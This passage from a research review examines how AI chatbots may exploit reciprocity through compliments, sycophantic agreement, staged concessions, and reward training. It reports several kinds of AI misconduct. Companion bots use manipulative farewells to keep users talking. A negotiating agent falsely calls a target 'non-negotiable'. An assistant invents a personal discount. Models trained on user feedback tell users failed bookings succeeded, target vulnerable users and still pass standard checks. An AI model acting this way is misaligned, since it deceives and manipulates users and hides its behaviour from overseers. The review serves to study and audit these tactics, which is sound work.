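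This is weak evidence that users felt obliged to the chatbot. After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt just after the reply, and how much they had wanted to continue for fun. The researchers then estimated which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the teaser, though people who had stayed may have concluded afterwards that they must have been curious. Anger helped explain the additional messages after all five tactics, as some people wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects. Nothing in the results suggests that users felt indebted, and the questions about guilt were about leaving rather than owing the chatbot anything.

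The teaser also comes in the wrong order for reciprocity, because the chatbot promises something if the user stays but gives nothing beforehand. In the 1992 postal survey, money worked when it was enclosed but hardly at all when it was only promised. Any sense of debt in the companion experiment would have to come from the conversation before the farewell. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. If people were repaying the companion for its company, the longer conversation should have strengthened the effect.

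People did follow some social rules. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative reply, and found polite responses in 43% of them. One person reassured a pleading companion chatbot that it had been "more than enough". This politeness is a reason to take social pressure from chatbots seriously, even though Heyselaar found that people are no longer polite to desktop computers. But 75% of the people in these conversations also repeated that they wanted to leave, so many were probably just trying to end the conversation kindly.

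In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined that it came from a companion app they used. They saw the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. The clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to do all three. An operator that relied on complaints to find manipulation would therefore probably miss the teaser, which kept people talking longest.

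## Compliments and agreement from AI systems

A compliment, if it counts as a favour, is the easiest one a chatbot can do for someone. Psychologists group compliments with agreement and small favours as forms of ingratiation, which means making yourself likeable to influence someone. People sometimes do something in return for a compliment, much as they would for a gift. Language models often praise and agree with their users, and researchers have begun to measure the effects, but in the main experiments no request followed the praise or agreement.

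### Whether people repay compliments

The clearest evidence that a compliment can work as a gift comes from an experiment on ice cream sales, reported in *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions* (Kirchler and Palan, 2017). Three men bought vanilla cones from 36 salespeople at McDonald's restaurants in Innsbruck and Munich. Each salesperson served all three men, a few minutes apart. One man only placed his order. Another added, "You have the best ice cream in town." The third tipped in advance, giving 13% of the price on average. The men swapped roles between restaurants, and weighed each cone once they were out of the salesperson's sight.

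The cones weighed 106 grams on average after a plain order, 117 grams after a compliment and 127 grams after a tip. The compliment had about half the effect of the tip, but it was better value once the tip was counted in the price. Customers got 146 grams per euro with a compliment, 140 with a tip and 132 with neither.

The compliment led the McDonald's salespeople to serve more ice cream, even though they could take little credit for its quality. They may have been more willing to do so because the extra ice cream cost them nothing. In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, people were also more willing to return a favour when it was at someone else's expense. The customers hadn't asked for larger cones, so the ice cream experiment shows that compliments can make people more generous, but not that they make people more likely to grant a request.

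In a second experiment, customers bought durum doner from the same salesperson on five consecutive days, giving a compliment, a tip or neither each time. The effect of the compliments grew over the week, while tips had a larger but steady effect. A sense of debt doesn't easily explain the growth, because a salesperson who repaid Monday's compliment with extra meat that day would owe nothing on Tuesday. A better explanation is that the salesperson grew fonder of a friendly regular or hoped to keep his business.

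A compliment can also change how people see themselves. Macmillan's *The effect of self-perception processes on compliance*, a page from a psychology textbook, summarises a 2003 study by Burger and Caldwell in which people complimented on being thoughtful and caring were more likely to agree to donate their time. The textbook attributes this to self-perception, since someone who has just been called caring may agree in order to live up to the description. On this explanation, they don't owe the person who praised them anything, and they should be just as willing to help somebody else. But the compliment has to suit the request, so praising a user's taste in boots would not make them feel more charitable.

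The evidence is mixed. In *Need help?*, a post on the Leiden Psychology Blog, a researcher reports that people who give compliments are liked more but receive less help. If that result is reliable, one possible reason is that a compliment just before a request looks like a tactic.

People also return compliments. W. P. Carey School of Business' *The surprising power of giving a compliment back* (2026) describes research on customers who praise someone serving them, such as a hair stylist. If the stylist returns the compliment, customers feel better about the service and are more willing to recommend it. A chatbot that responds to a user's thanks with praise might win its operator a recommendation in the same way, without asking for one.

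*New perspectives on the praise literature* (Morton, Mikolajczak and Luminet, 2020) points out that research on compliments is scarce. Most of it concerns students and has found compliments relatively ineffective as a teaching tool. The studies of salespeople and volunteers show that compliments sometimes make people more helpful, but don't separate a sense of obligation from other possible reasons.

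### Flattery from older computers

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether flattery from a computer works. In the study, 41 people did a cooperative task with a computer that gave each person one of three types of feedback. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that flattery from the computer had effects similar to flattery from humans.

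In *Clifford Nass on ‘seductive’ tech*, an article based on an interview with Nass, Bosker (2013) adds that flattery affects people even when they know the machine is producing words at random. By Gouldner's criteria, random praise creates no debt. If people enjoy it anyway, the most likely reason is that praise is pleasant to hear.

The experiment had only about 14 people per type of feedback, so it could reliably detect only large effects. Enjoying flattery also doesn't show that a person would comply with a request. Heyselaar failed to replicate a similar result, on politeness to desktop computers, which is a reason to doubt that people would respond to the same machine in the same way now.

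### When sycophancy becomes reciprocity pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what is accurate or useful. It can arise because training rewards models for winning approval. A sycophantic model may tell every user that their question is excellent. This praise can do harm, but it isn't reciprocity pressure if the model never asks for anything in return.

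Praise from an AI assistant counts as manipulation through reciprocity only if the assistant also makes a request that serves its training objective, its developer or the operator, and gives more praise when there is something to gain.

Suppose the shopping assistant compliments the user's taste in 60% of its conversations, whether or not its system prompt includes an instruction to sell memberships. The assistant is sycophantic, and the compliments may help it sell, but the instruction did not cause them. If it compliments users in 60% of conversations with that instruction and 20% without it, the instruction probably caused the difference. This comparison is the test of intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed, applied to compliments instead of discount codes.

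Even when praise rises with the stakes, it may be meant to win liking or trust rather than to create a sense of debt, and a transcript will rarely show which. A remark such as "after all the encouragement I've given you" would be strong evidence of an appeal to debt, but most flattery contains nothing so explicit. An auditor who finds this pattern can therefore report strategic flattery with some confidence, but reciprocity pressure only as one possible explanation.

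Agreement is harder than praise to recognise as a favour. People usually see a compliment as a kindness, but someone whose chatbot takes their side in an argument may just conclude that they were right. If they think the chatbot gave its honest judgment, they have no reason to feel grateful for it.

### What agreement does to users

The main experiments on this are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in March 2026. To measure how often models take the user's side, the researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers ran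 these tests between March and August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a GPT-4o reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The system prompt told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

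The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI took their side. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
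| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In the more realistic second experiment, people whose AI agreed with them were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They were also 13% more inclined to use the model again.

These figures may overstate the effect of agreement itself, because the study compared the agreeing AI with one that condemned the user, not with a neutral one. For example, agreement might not have raised trust at all if being told that they had behaved badly made people trust the other AI less. The evidence of dependence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants said after one session that they would use the model again, but Cheng and colleagues didn't track whether anyone did.

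The results give little sign that people felt they owed the AI anything. In the first experiment, the researchers made some replies sound like a close friend and others more like a machine. The friendly style made no difference to how people judged the dispute. If people had sided with the AI because they liked it or wanted to repay its kindness, the friendly replies should have swayed them more.

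Participants also described the agreeable AI and the critical one as "objective" or "fair" about equally often, which suggests that many did not see the agreeable AI's agreement as a kindness. A simpler explanation is that they heard one side of the argument, since the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

The model in these experiments didn't ask users for anything, so the experiments can't show whether agreement makes people more compliant. But they do suggest that agreement might give an assistant more chances to make a request, by leading users to trust it more and come back more often.

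### Sycophancy without persuasion

In a study of spoken conversations, Frantzi and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion. At the start and end of the study, they asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). In between, a control group recorded a short statement of their views, while everyone else talked to GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, for about ten minutes on average.

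The researchers randomly assigned the model's position. In one group the model held that feminism had not gone far enough, in another that feminism had gone too far, and in a third it had no instructions to take a side. No system prompt included instructions to persuade anyone.

| Model's instructions | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | Conversations with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
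| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |
| No position | −0.37 | 98.2% |

The model moved people towards whichever position it was assigned. With no assigned position, it still moved them towards "not far enough", and it had more effect on people who initially disagreed, so it was not only echoing its users.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label 452 transcripts. On 19 test transcripts, its labels agreed with a human coder's 92% of the time, averaged over everything it labelled. The definition of sycophancy included both open agreement and disagreement so soft or indirect that it left the user's opinion effectively unchallenged.

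People in sycophantic conversations changed their opinions about as much as others did. The estimated difference was −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25, and it did not depend significantly on what people had thought beforehand. But they felt that the AI agreed with them more (by 2.65 points), felt more positive (1.90) and found it more persuasive (1.70).

The finding about opinions is weaker than it looks. The researchers observed sycophancy but did not assign it, so other differences between the conversations could have hidden an effect. Also, only about 40 conversations lacked sycophancy, if the three groups were about the same size. With a standard error of 0.25, the true difference could be about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the effect of the model that argued feminism had gone too far.

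Sycophancy could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. If it made the model more persuasive whichever side the model took, it would have lowered scores in one group and raised them in the other. In their main results, Frantzi and colleagues checked whether the effect of sycophancy on opinions varied with people's initial views, but not whether it varied with the model's position.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In Cheng's experiments, the sycophantic AI and the critical one argued for opposite conclusions, as the two versions of GPT-4o did on feminism. In both papers, people moved towards the conclusion the AI supported. Frantzi and colleagues used "sycophancy" mostly to describe how the model handled the conversation, whereas Cheng and colleagues used it to describe the model's verdict. Together, the results suggest that a model's arguments change people's minds,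 while its flattering manner mainly changes how they feel about the conversation.

That manner may still hide weak arguments. When the model had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the stated reasons of 92% of users who agreed with it but only 24% of those who didn't. It also hedged and changed the subject more often. Yet people found it about as persuasive as the other two versions. Asking users whether a chatbot has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out, just as it was when doctors were asked about the influence of drug companies.

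### Obligation, liking, trust or lowered scrutiny

When a user grants a request after an assistant praises them, obligation is the explanation with the least direct support. None of these experiments on language models asked people whether they felt they owed the AI anything. The ice cream experiment is consistent with obligation, but it took place face to face, and a salesperson might value a compliment meant for them more than one from software that praises everybody.

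Liking has somewhat better support as an explanation. It is consistent with the growing effect of repeated compliments on doner sellers, and people felt more positive after sycophantic conversations with GPT-4o. However, the Leiden researcher found that compliments increased liking but reduced help, and a friendly style did not make Cheng's participants more likely to accept the AI's verdict.

Trust is the most plausible explanation when a chatbot gives advice. In both of Cheng's experiments, people trusted the agreeable AI's competence and morals more, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there was no neutral comparison. Trust should matter most when the request is a recommendation. A user who trusts the shopping assistant's judgement has a reason to believe what it says about the members' club, but no particular reason to give it a five-star rating as a favour.

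The remaining possibility is that praise makes people less critical. Users felt more strongly that GPT-4o agreed with them when it was sycophantic, especially when it had taken a side, and people who feel that an assistant agrees with them may not check its claims carefully. However, if praise had this effect, the sycophantic conversations should have changed more minds. Frantzi and colleagues found no sign of that, although their test could have missed a moderate effect.

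The type of request can help to separate these explanations. If praise makes users more likely to buy what the assistant recommends but no more likely to do it a favour, the cause is probably trust or lowered scrutiny. If praise also makes them more willing to do things that benefit only the operator, such as leaving a good review, liking and obligation become more plausible. Having a different assistant make the request would then help to rule out self-perception, since users who have come to see themselves as generous should be generous to both assistants.

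## Concessions from AI systems

In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester opens with a large request that people will refuse, then retreats to the smaller one they wanted from the start. The retreat looks like a concession. If the other person treats it as a favour, under the norm of reciprocity they owe something in return, and the easiest way to repay it is to agree to the smaller request.

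Psychologists have tested the technique on people for fifty years, but almost always with a human making the requests. In the closest test with a machine, a robot that used the technique got no benefit from it. Experiments in which people bargain with language models have mostly tested other things.

### The trip to the zoo

Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the door-in-the-face technique in 1975. Experimenters stopped students on a university campus and asked them to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years. When the students refused, the experimenters asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. In the first experiment, 50% agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the larger request, compared with 16.7% of those asked only about the zoo, according to the review of human studies in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and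 Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026).

Contrast might explain this, since two hours sounds trivial next to two years. To test this, the researchers described the large request to some students without asking them to do it. These students could make the same comparison, but they had refused nothing and the experimenter had not backed down. In another control group, one person made the large request and a different person asked about the zoo. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 10.5% of that group agreed, compared with about 32% of students who heard only the zoo request. That drop could be due to chance, but contrast alone should have raised agreement. Jordan concludes from these controls that the technique needs both a real refusal and an apparent concession by the same requester.

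A third experiment, with 72 students, tested whether any two requests in a row would have the same effect. Some students first heard a different request about as small as the zoo trip. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed their plan in advance. They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne with the same questions, according to Genschow's article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. The percentages below come from extracts of the paper on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021).

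| What people heard before the zoo request | Agreed in 1975 | Agreed in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| The large request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Another small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The first and last rows of the replication differ by 13 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce about three times in a hundred. Genschow and colleagues left out people who had agreed to the large request, which probably made the effect look slightly smaller, because most of them would have agreed to the zoo trip too. The participants were students, three-quarters of them women, and all were willing to stop and talk to a stranger.

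### How large the effect is

The effect is small across many experiments. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and people agreeing to the request, based on 89 comparisons. The correlation with people actually doing what was asked was 0.08, based on 53 comparisons. Both are below the roughly 0.2 found in the larger experiments on small favours. The gap between agreeing and doing matters less in a chat, where a user who agrees to give a phone number usually types it straight away.

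Jordan's review also lists conditions that affect the result. The technique requires one continuing interaction with no delay between the requests, conditions a chatbot meets by default. It works better for good causes than for selling, which is a disadvantage for most commercial chatbots. If the opening request seems excessive or illegitimate, the requester can do worse than by asking directly. For example, an assistant that first demanded a user's bank password would be unlikely to get an email address by asking for that instead.

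### Concession, guilt or looking helpful

Cialdini explained the effect as reciprocal concession. The requester has given way, so the other person feels they should too. Genschow and colleagues interpret their replication as support for this explanation, but their control groups mainly rule out the possibility that a second request is enough by itself. People might also have agreed to the zoo trip because they felt guilty about refusing the first request or wanted to look helpful after seeming unhelpful.

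Guilt explains well why good causes matter, since many people feel bad about turning away a charity but few feel bad about turning down an expensive coat. It explains less well why the second request must come from the same person, because agreeing to help anyone with the same cause should relieve the guilt. Jordan's review also notes that a second requester can succeed if the first one stays in the room to watch, which fits a wish to look helpful.

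Refusing can also change how people see themselves. UT Austin (2013) describes three experiments with 710 people in which the technique could backfire among those thinking abstractly, who were more likely to conclude from their refusal that they were selfish. This suggests that guilt and a wish to look helpful don't fully explain the technique, since people who felt selfish should then have been especially keen to make up for it.

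These explanations lead to different predictions about AI systems. People report less guilt about exploiting a machine than a person, so a technique that relies on guilt should be much less effective when an AI system uses it. Reciprocal concession could still work if users believed that the assistant, or somebody behind it, had really given something up.

### What a staged concession looks like in a chat

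*How to Use Marketing Psychology to Increase Customer Value*, from the chatbot-marketing company Customers.ai, recommends the simplest version of the tactic, which is to present an expensive offer first and a more modest one after the customer declines. It says that people also feel the urge to repay a concession when a bot makes it, and that the company has "seen this work". This is evidence that sellers consider the tactic, but only weak evidence that it succeeds. An AI assistant could use the same tactic to get personal data, by asking for a user's full contact list and then settling for a phone number.

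Suppose the shop with the walking boots sells membership of its club to everyone for £6 a month, and uses the system prompt to instruct its assistant to offer a premium club at £15 first. The assistant writes, "I'd recommend our premium club, which is £15 a month." The user answers, "No, that's far too much." The assistant replies, "Fair enough. I don't normally do this, but for you I could go down to £6." The user says, "Oh, all right then."

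An honest assistant would have opened with, "We have two clubs, at £6 and £15 a month, and you don't need either to buy the boots." If the user had turned down the £15 club, it would have added, "The other is £6, the same as for everybody." The user might still join, and £6 would still look cheap beside £15. But they would not believe that the assistant had made an exception for them, and they would not have to refuse an offer before hearing a price that was available all along.

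The claim of a personal exception is the most harmful part of this tactic. Without it, offering a cheaper product after an expensive one is ordinary selling, and the first offer is genuine if the shop would gladly have sold the premium club.

When both sides know they are haggling, the terms are an open trade, and a shopper can see a reason to accept them without feeling indebted. Nibble, a chatbot used by online shops, appears when a shopper clicks a button to negotiate the price. According to RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?* (2023), it may grant a discount or free shipping if the shopper buys within a set time or adds a second item. Fortune (2024) reports that people on social media compared who could get the best discount from the bot, which suggests that they saw it as a game. A time limit can still put pressure on shoppers, but through urgency rather than a sense of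 debt.

A refusal followed by partial help can work like an inflated price followed by a discount. For example, a customer service chatbot might tell a customer that it can't refund a faulty kettle, then offer a £10 voucher "as a one-off" and ask the customer to close the complaint. If the shop's policy allowed a full refund, the refusal was false and the voucher only looks like a concession. Partial help usually isn't an attempt to get something in return, though, as when an assistant declines to write a student's essay but offers comments on a draft.

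A concession may be a point in an argument rather than money. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of research on people, reports that people who acknowledge being persuaded by a partner become more likely to persuade that partner in turn, while those who make a show of resisting meet resistance. A chatbot could exploit this by agreeing with a user's complaint that a pair of premium boots is heavy, then insisting that the boots are the only safe choice. One check is whether it would also mention the weight to a user who had never complained about it. If it wouldn't, the concession is probably meant to win agreement rather than to describe the boots.

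### A robot in a pedestrian zone

Büttner and colleagues tried the 1975 script with a humanoid robot in Goslar, Germany. The robot followed a fixed script and ran no AI. It asked 53 passers-by to spend two hours a week for two years helping international students get to know German culture. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. Another 49 people heard only the smaller request.

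The plan relied on people refusing the two-year commitment, but 13 agreed to it. Of the 40 who refused, nine accepted the smaller request (22.5%), compared with 25 of the 49 who heard only that request (51%). This comparison is not fair evidence of a backfire, because it leaves out the 13 most willing people, who would probably have agreed to the single event too. Counting everyone who agreed to either request gives 41.5% against 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

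With so few participants, the true effect could lie anywhere between a fall of about 29 percentage points and a rise of about 10, so a small benefit is still possible. The result is also weak evidence about sincere requests, since several participants explained afterwards that they had only been testing the speech recognition and had answered yes or no at random. A researcher had introduced them to the robot, and they didn't expect anyone to hold them to their answers.

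The lack of a human face doesn't seem to be why the technique fails. For a student thesis at the University of Twente, Schabos made the requests through an online questionnaire with 107 participants. Of those who first received a large request to volunteer for animal protection, 85% complied with the smaller one, compared with 65% of those who received only the smaller one. The two results don't conflict, because nobody in that experiment was dealing with a machine that made its own requests.

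### Bargaining with language models

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people divide 100 points with another person or GPT-5.4. The players took turns making offers, and the points lost value with each refusal. People offered other humans 41.7 points on average and the model 38.2. They accepted unequal opening offers about equally often from humans (85.3%) and from the model (86.0%).

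Acceptance of the model's unequal offers rose to 97.6% in a version where its earnings could go to another participant. Fu and colleagues attribute this to concern for the person who would benefit, which would match the finding that people return favours to a machine when a human receives its earnings. But participants learned only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted low offers because they expected a share of the AI's points. Each person also made several of these decisions, but the simplest tests treated every decision as independent, which overstates how certain the difference is.

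These games don't test a staged concession, because GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds and most games ended at the first offer. A test of the door-in-the-face technique would have required the model to open with a low offer, such as 10 points, be refused, and then raise it to 40 as an apparent concession.

A chatbot can win larger concessions by competing than by collaborating. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, ran three experiments in which students or professional negotiators played a supplier facing a ChatGPT-based buyer. When instructed to compete, the chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. When instructed to collaborate, it won more trust and a stronger desire to deal with it again. The suppliers also matched the competitive chatbot's wording more closely, so they reciprocated its style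 even though they didn't repay collaboration with larger discounts. An operator might therefore choose a competitive chatbot for a one-time deal and a collaborative one to build loyalty.

People may also take a machine's first price more seriously than a person's. Fu and colleagues describe scenario experiments from 2024 in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. An inflated opening price from an AI system might then influence people because they treat it as information, even if they don't feel indebted.

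### How models concede on their own

Language models can open high and concede slowly without being told to. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared several small OpenAI models with human negotiators. Opening with a firm figure and conceding gradually was the most common strategy of GPT-4.1-nano, at 50%, and of GPT-4o-mini, at 34%, while the humans used it 18% of the time. Some models also invented alternative offers, one of them in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the humans. But the models were often bad at conceding gradually, and several AI sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early.

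Other models concede too readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tended to make concessions to win acceptance, while people kept closer to fair exchanges. A model's readiness to please leads it to make real concessions, which leave its operator with a worse deal.

The setting can change how a model makes concessions. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), AI agents negotiated for a user who was either present or absent. With the user present, they made smaller concessions in six of seven games and spread them over an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. In one case, the user had called a target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". A staged concession needs a false limit like this, which makes any later movement look like a sacrifice.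 Smaller concessions were only weakly related to better deals.

In some products, the model doesn't decide the concessions. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code calculates every price and the language model only supplies the wording. If such a system wrote that it had "stretched the budget for you", an investigator would have to read the pricing rules to find out whether that was true, because testing the model alone wouldn't show it.

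### Why foot-in-the-door is different

The foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one, has worked better for machines. Büttner and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and Liang in which a robot using it strongly influenced people, whether or not the robot seemed credible. In an online experiment with a customer-service chatbot, people's need to stay consistent with their earlier agreement also made them more likely to comply.

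These results don't show that people repay concessions from machines. In foot-in-the-door, the requester gives nothing up, and the person has agreed to the first request rather than refused it. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes the effect to several processes, including self-perception, consistency and commitment. Someone who has agreed to answer one question may come to see themselves as helpful and act that way, without feeling any debt to the robot.

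The order of answers in a transcript helps to distinguish a concession from a series of escalating requests. A shopping assistant that gets a postcode, then an email address, then a phone number is building on earlier agreements. If it asks for all three at once, is refused, and then asks for only the phone number, it is relying on the refusal.

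## How training can reward the pattern, and how to check for it

An AI system could learn to do favours before making requests without anyone intending it to. If a developer trains a model to increase sales, ratings or return visits, and small favours raise those numbers, training will make favours more common. Training on such rewards has produced related behaviours, including flattery and false claims. None of the studies below reports a model learning to do favours before requests, but most used very short exchanges or measured other things.

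### How a model could learn the pattern

Suppose the developer of the boot shop's assistant trains it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if a user joins the members' club and 0 if they don't. Before training, in a few conversations, the assistant happens to offer a discount code just before mentioning the club. If those users join slightly more often than others, training will make the assistant offer the code first more often. This doesn't require the model to have a plan or any notion of debt, and the result would be the same if the code worked by building trust instead of making users feel indebted.

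The reward also doesn't penalise the model for doing the favour, because it counts only sign-ups and the £8 comes out of the shop's revenue. A developer could subtract the cost of discounts from the reward, but the model could still offer compliments, extra information and made-up confidences without penalty. The reward doesn't reflect what happens after sign-up either, so a user who forgets about the subscription counts for as much as one who uses it every week.

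Ratings and sales encourage different parts of the pattern. Users probably rate favours well and sales pitches badly, so a reward based only on ratings should encourage favours without requests. A reward based only on sales should encourage requests, plus favours where they increase sales. If the developer rewards both, a favour could make up for the poor rating the request would otherwise receive.

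What the developer scores also matters. If each message gets its own score, training rewards offering a discount code only for what users think of that message, but if the whole conversation gets one score, training also rewards the offer when the user signs up several messages later.

### A worked example

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that reward alone doesn't decide what the model writes. In the version set out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. A larger β means that a change has to earn more reward to be worth making. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives the standard result for the best possible solution,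 where ∝ means "is proportional to":

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 5% of the assistant's replies use a favour to introduce the club, and the favour raises the share of users who join by 3 percentage points. Those replies then earn 0.03 more reward on average. If β is 0.01, training multiplies their weight by exp(0.03 / 0.01), or exp(3), which is about 20.1. Their weight becomes 0.05 × 20.1, or about 1.00, while the weight of the other replies stays at 0.95. Training therefore raises the tactic's share of replies from 5% to 1.00 / 1.95, or about 51%, even though the tactic has only a small effect on sales.

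This is an illustration with invented numbers, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Rise in sign-ups | β | Replies with the tactic before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.01 | 5% | 51% |
| 3 points | 0.02 | 5% | 19% |
| 3 points | 0.005 | 5% | 96% |
| 1 point | 0.01 | 5% | 13% |
| 3 points | 0.01 | 0.1% | 2% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so one can't tell whether a β of 0.01 is high or low without knowing the scale of the reward. The last row shows that a tactic the starting model hardly ever uses stays fairly rare, and one it never uses cannot grow. But some developers leave out the penalty by setting β to zero, and then nothing in the objective limits how common a tactic that raises the reward becomes. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent works that report better performance with this setting.

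Real training only approximates this solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula, though its β is the inverse of the one here, to work out when training makes a behaviour more common. Training does this when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(reward / β) among the starting model's replies to the same prompt. Correlation is enough, so a favour could become more common without causing any sales. For example, if replies that contain discount codes also explain delivery more clearly, and the clearer explanation causes the sales, training will increase both.

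### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate and deceive users. The researchers trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

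In another setting, modelled on therapy, only 2% of users rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues don't describe any case of a favour followed by a request. Their conversations lasted only one or two turns, which left little room for that pattern, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to be informative. The targeting is still a warning for shops, because a model trained on sales might learn to offer favours mainly to users who thank it warmly, much as drug companies buy meals mainly for doctors who respond to such gifts.

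OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and three days later it began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

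The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. If a model has learned to behave in ways that earn thumbs-up ratings, a trial that counts those ratings can't reveal the problem. OpenAI doesn't report that the model did favours for users and then made requests.

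Meta's experience suggests that training on ratings alone may discourage requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version with the strongest Love reward received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model had learned to end conversations because users often leave a heart at the end.

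Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model became warmer and asked for less, which is the opposite of the favour-then-request sequence. A reward for return visits or longer conversations would remove the advantage of saying goodbye. Han and colleagues list retention as a signal to explore in future. They also found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

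### Training on sales and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For sales, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitch. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

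The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The Llama model trained with comments beat the untrained model in 55.9% of sales contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The Qwen model trained without comments won only 50.1% of contests, yet its misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The rise in false claims may therefore come partly from the training method as well as from the pursuit of sales. In the election task, the Llama model trained with comments won 54.9% of contests, while disinformation in its campaign statements rose from 5.08% to 6.41%.

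People reacted much as the simulated customers had, preferring the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou studied single messages and did not look for favours in them, so their results can't show whether training on sales or votes teaches a model to give before it asks.

Companies now train models on the outcomes of real sales conversations. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes Javo, a sales agent made by his own company. Its developers fine-tuned an open model on 4.6 million commercial conversations. They then trained it on 190,000 pairs of seller's messages from similar points in a conversation, to prefer the message followed by progress towards a sale over the one followed by the customer stalling or leaving. This training would have rewarded any favour that tended to come just before a purchase.

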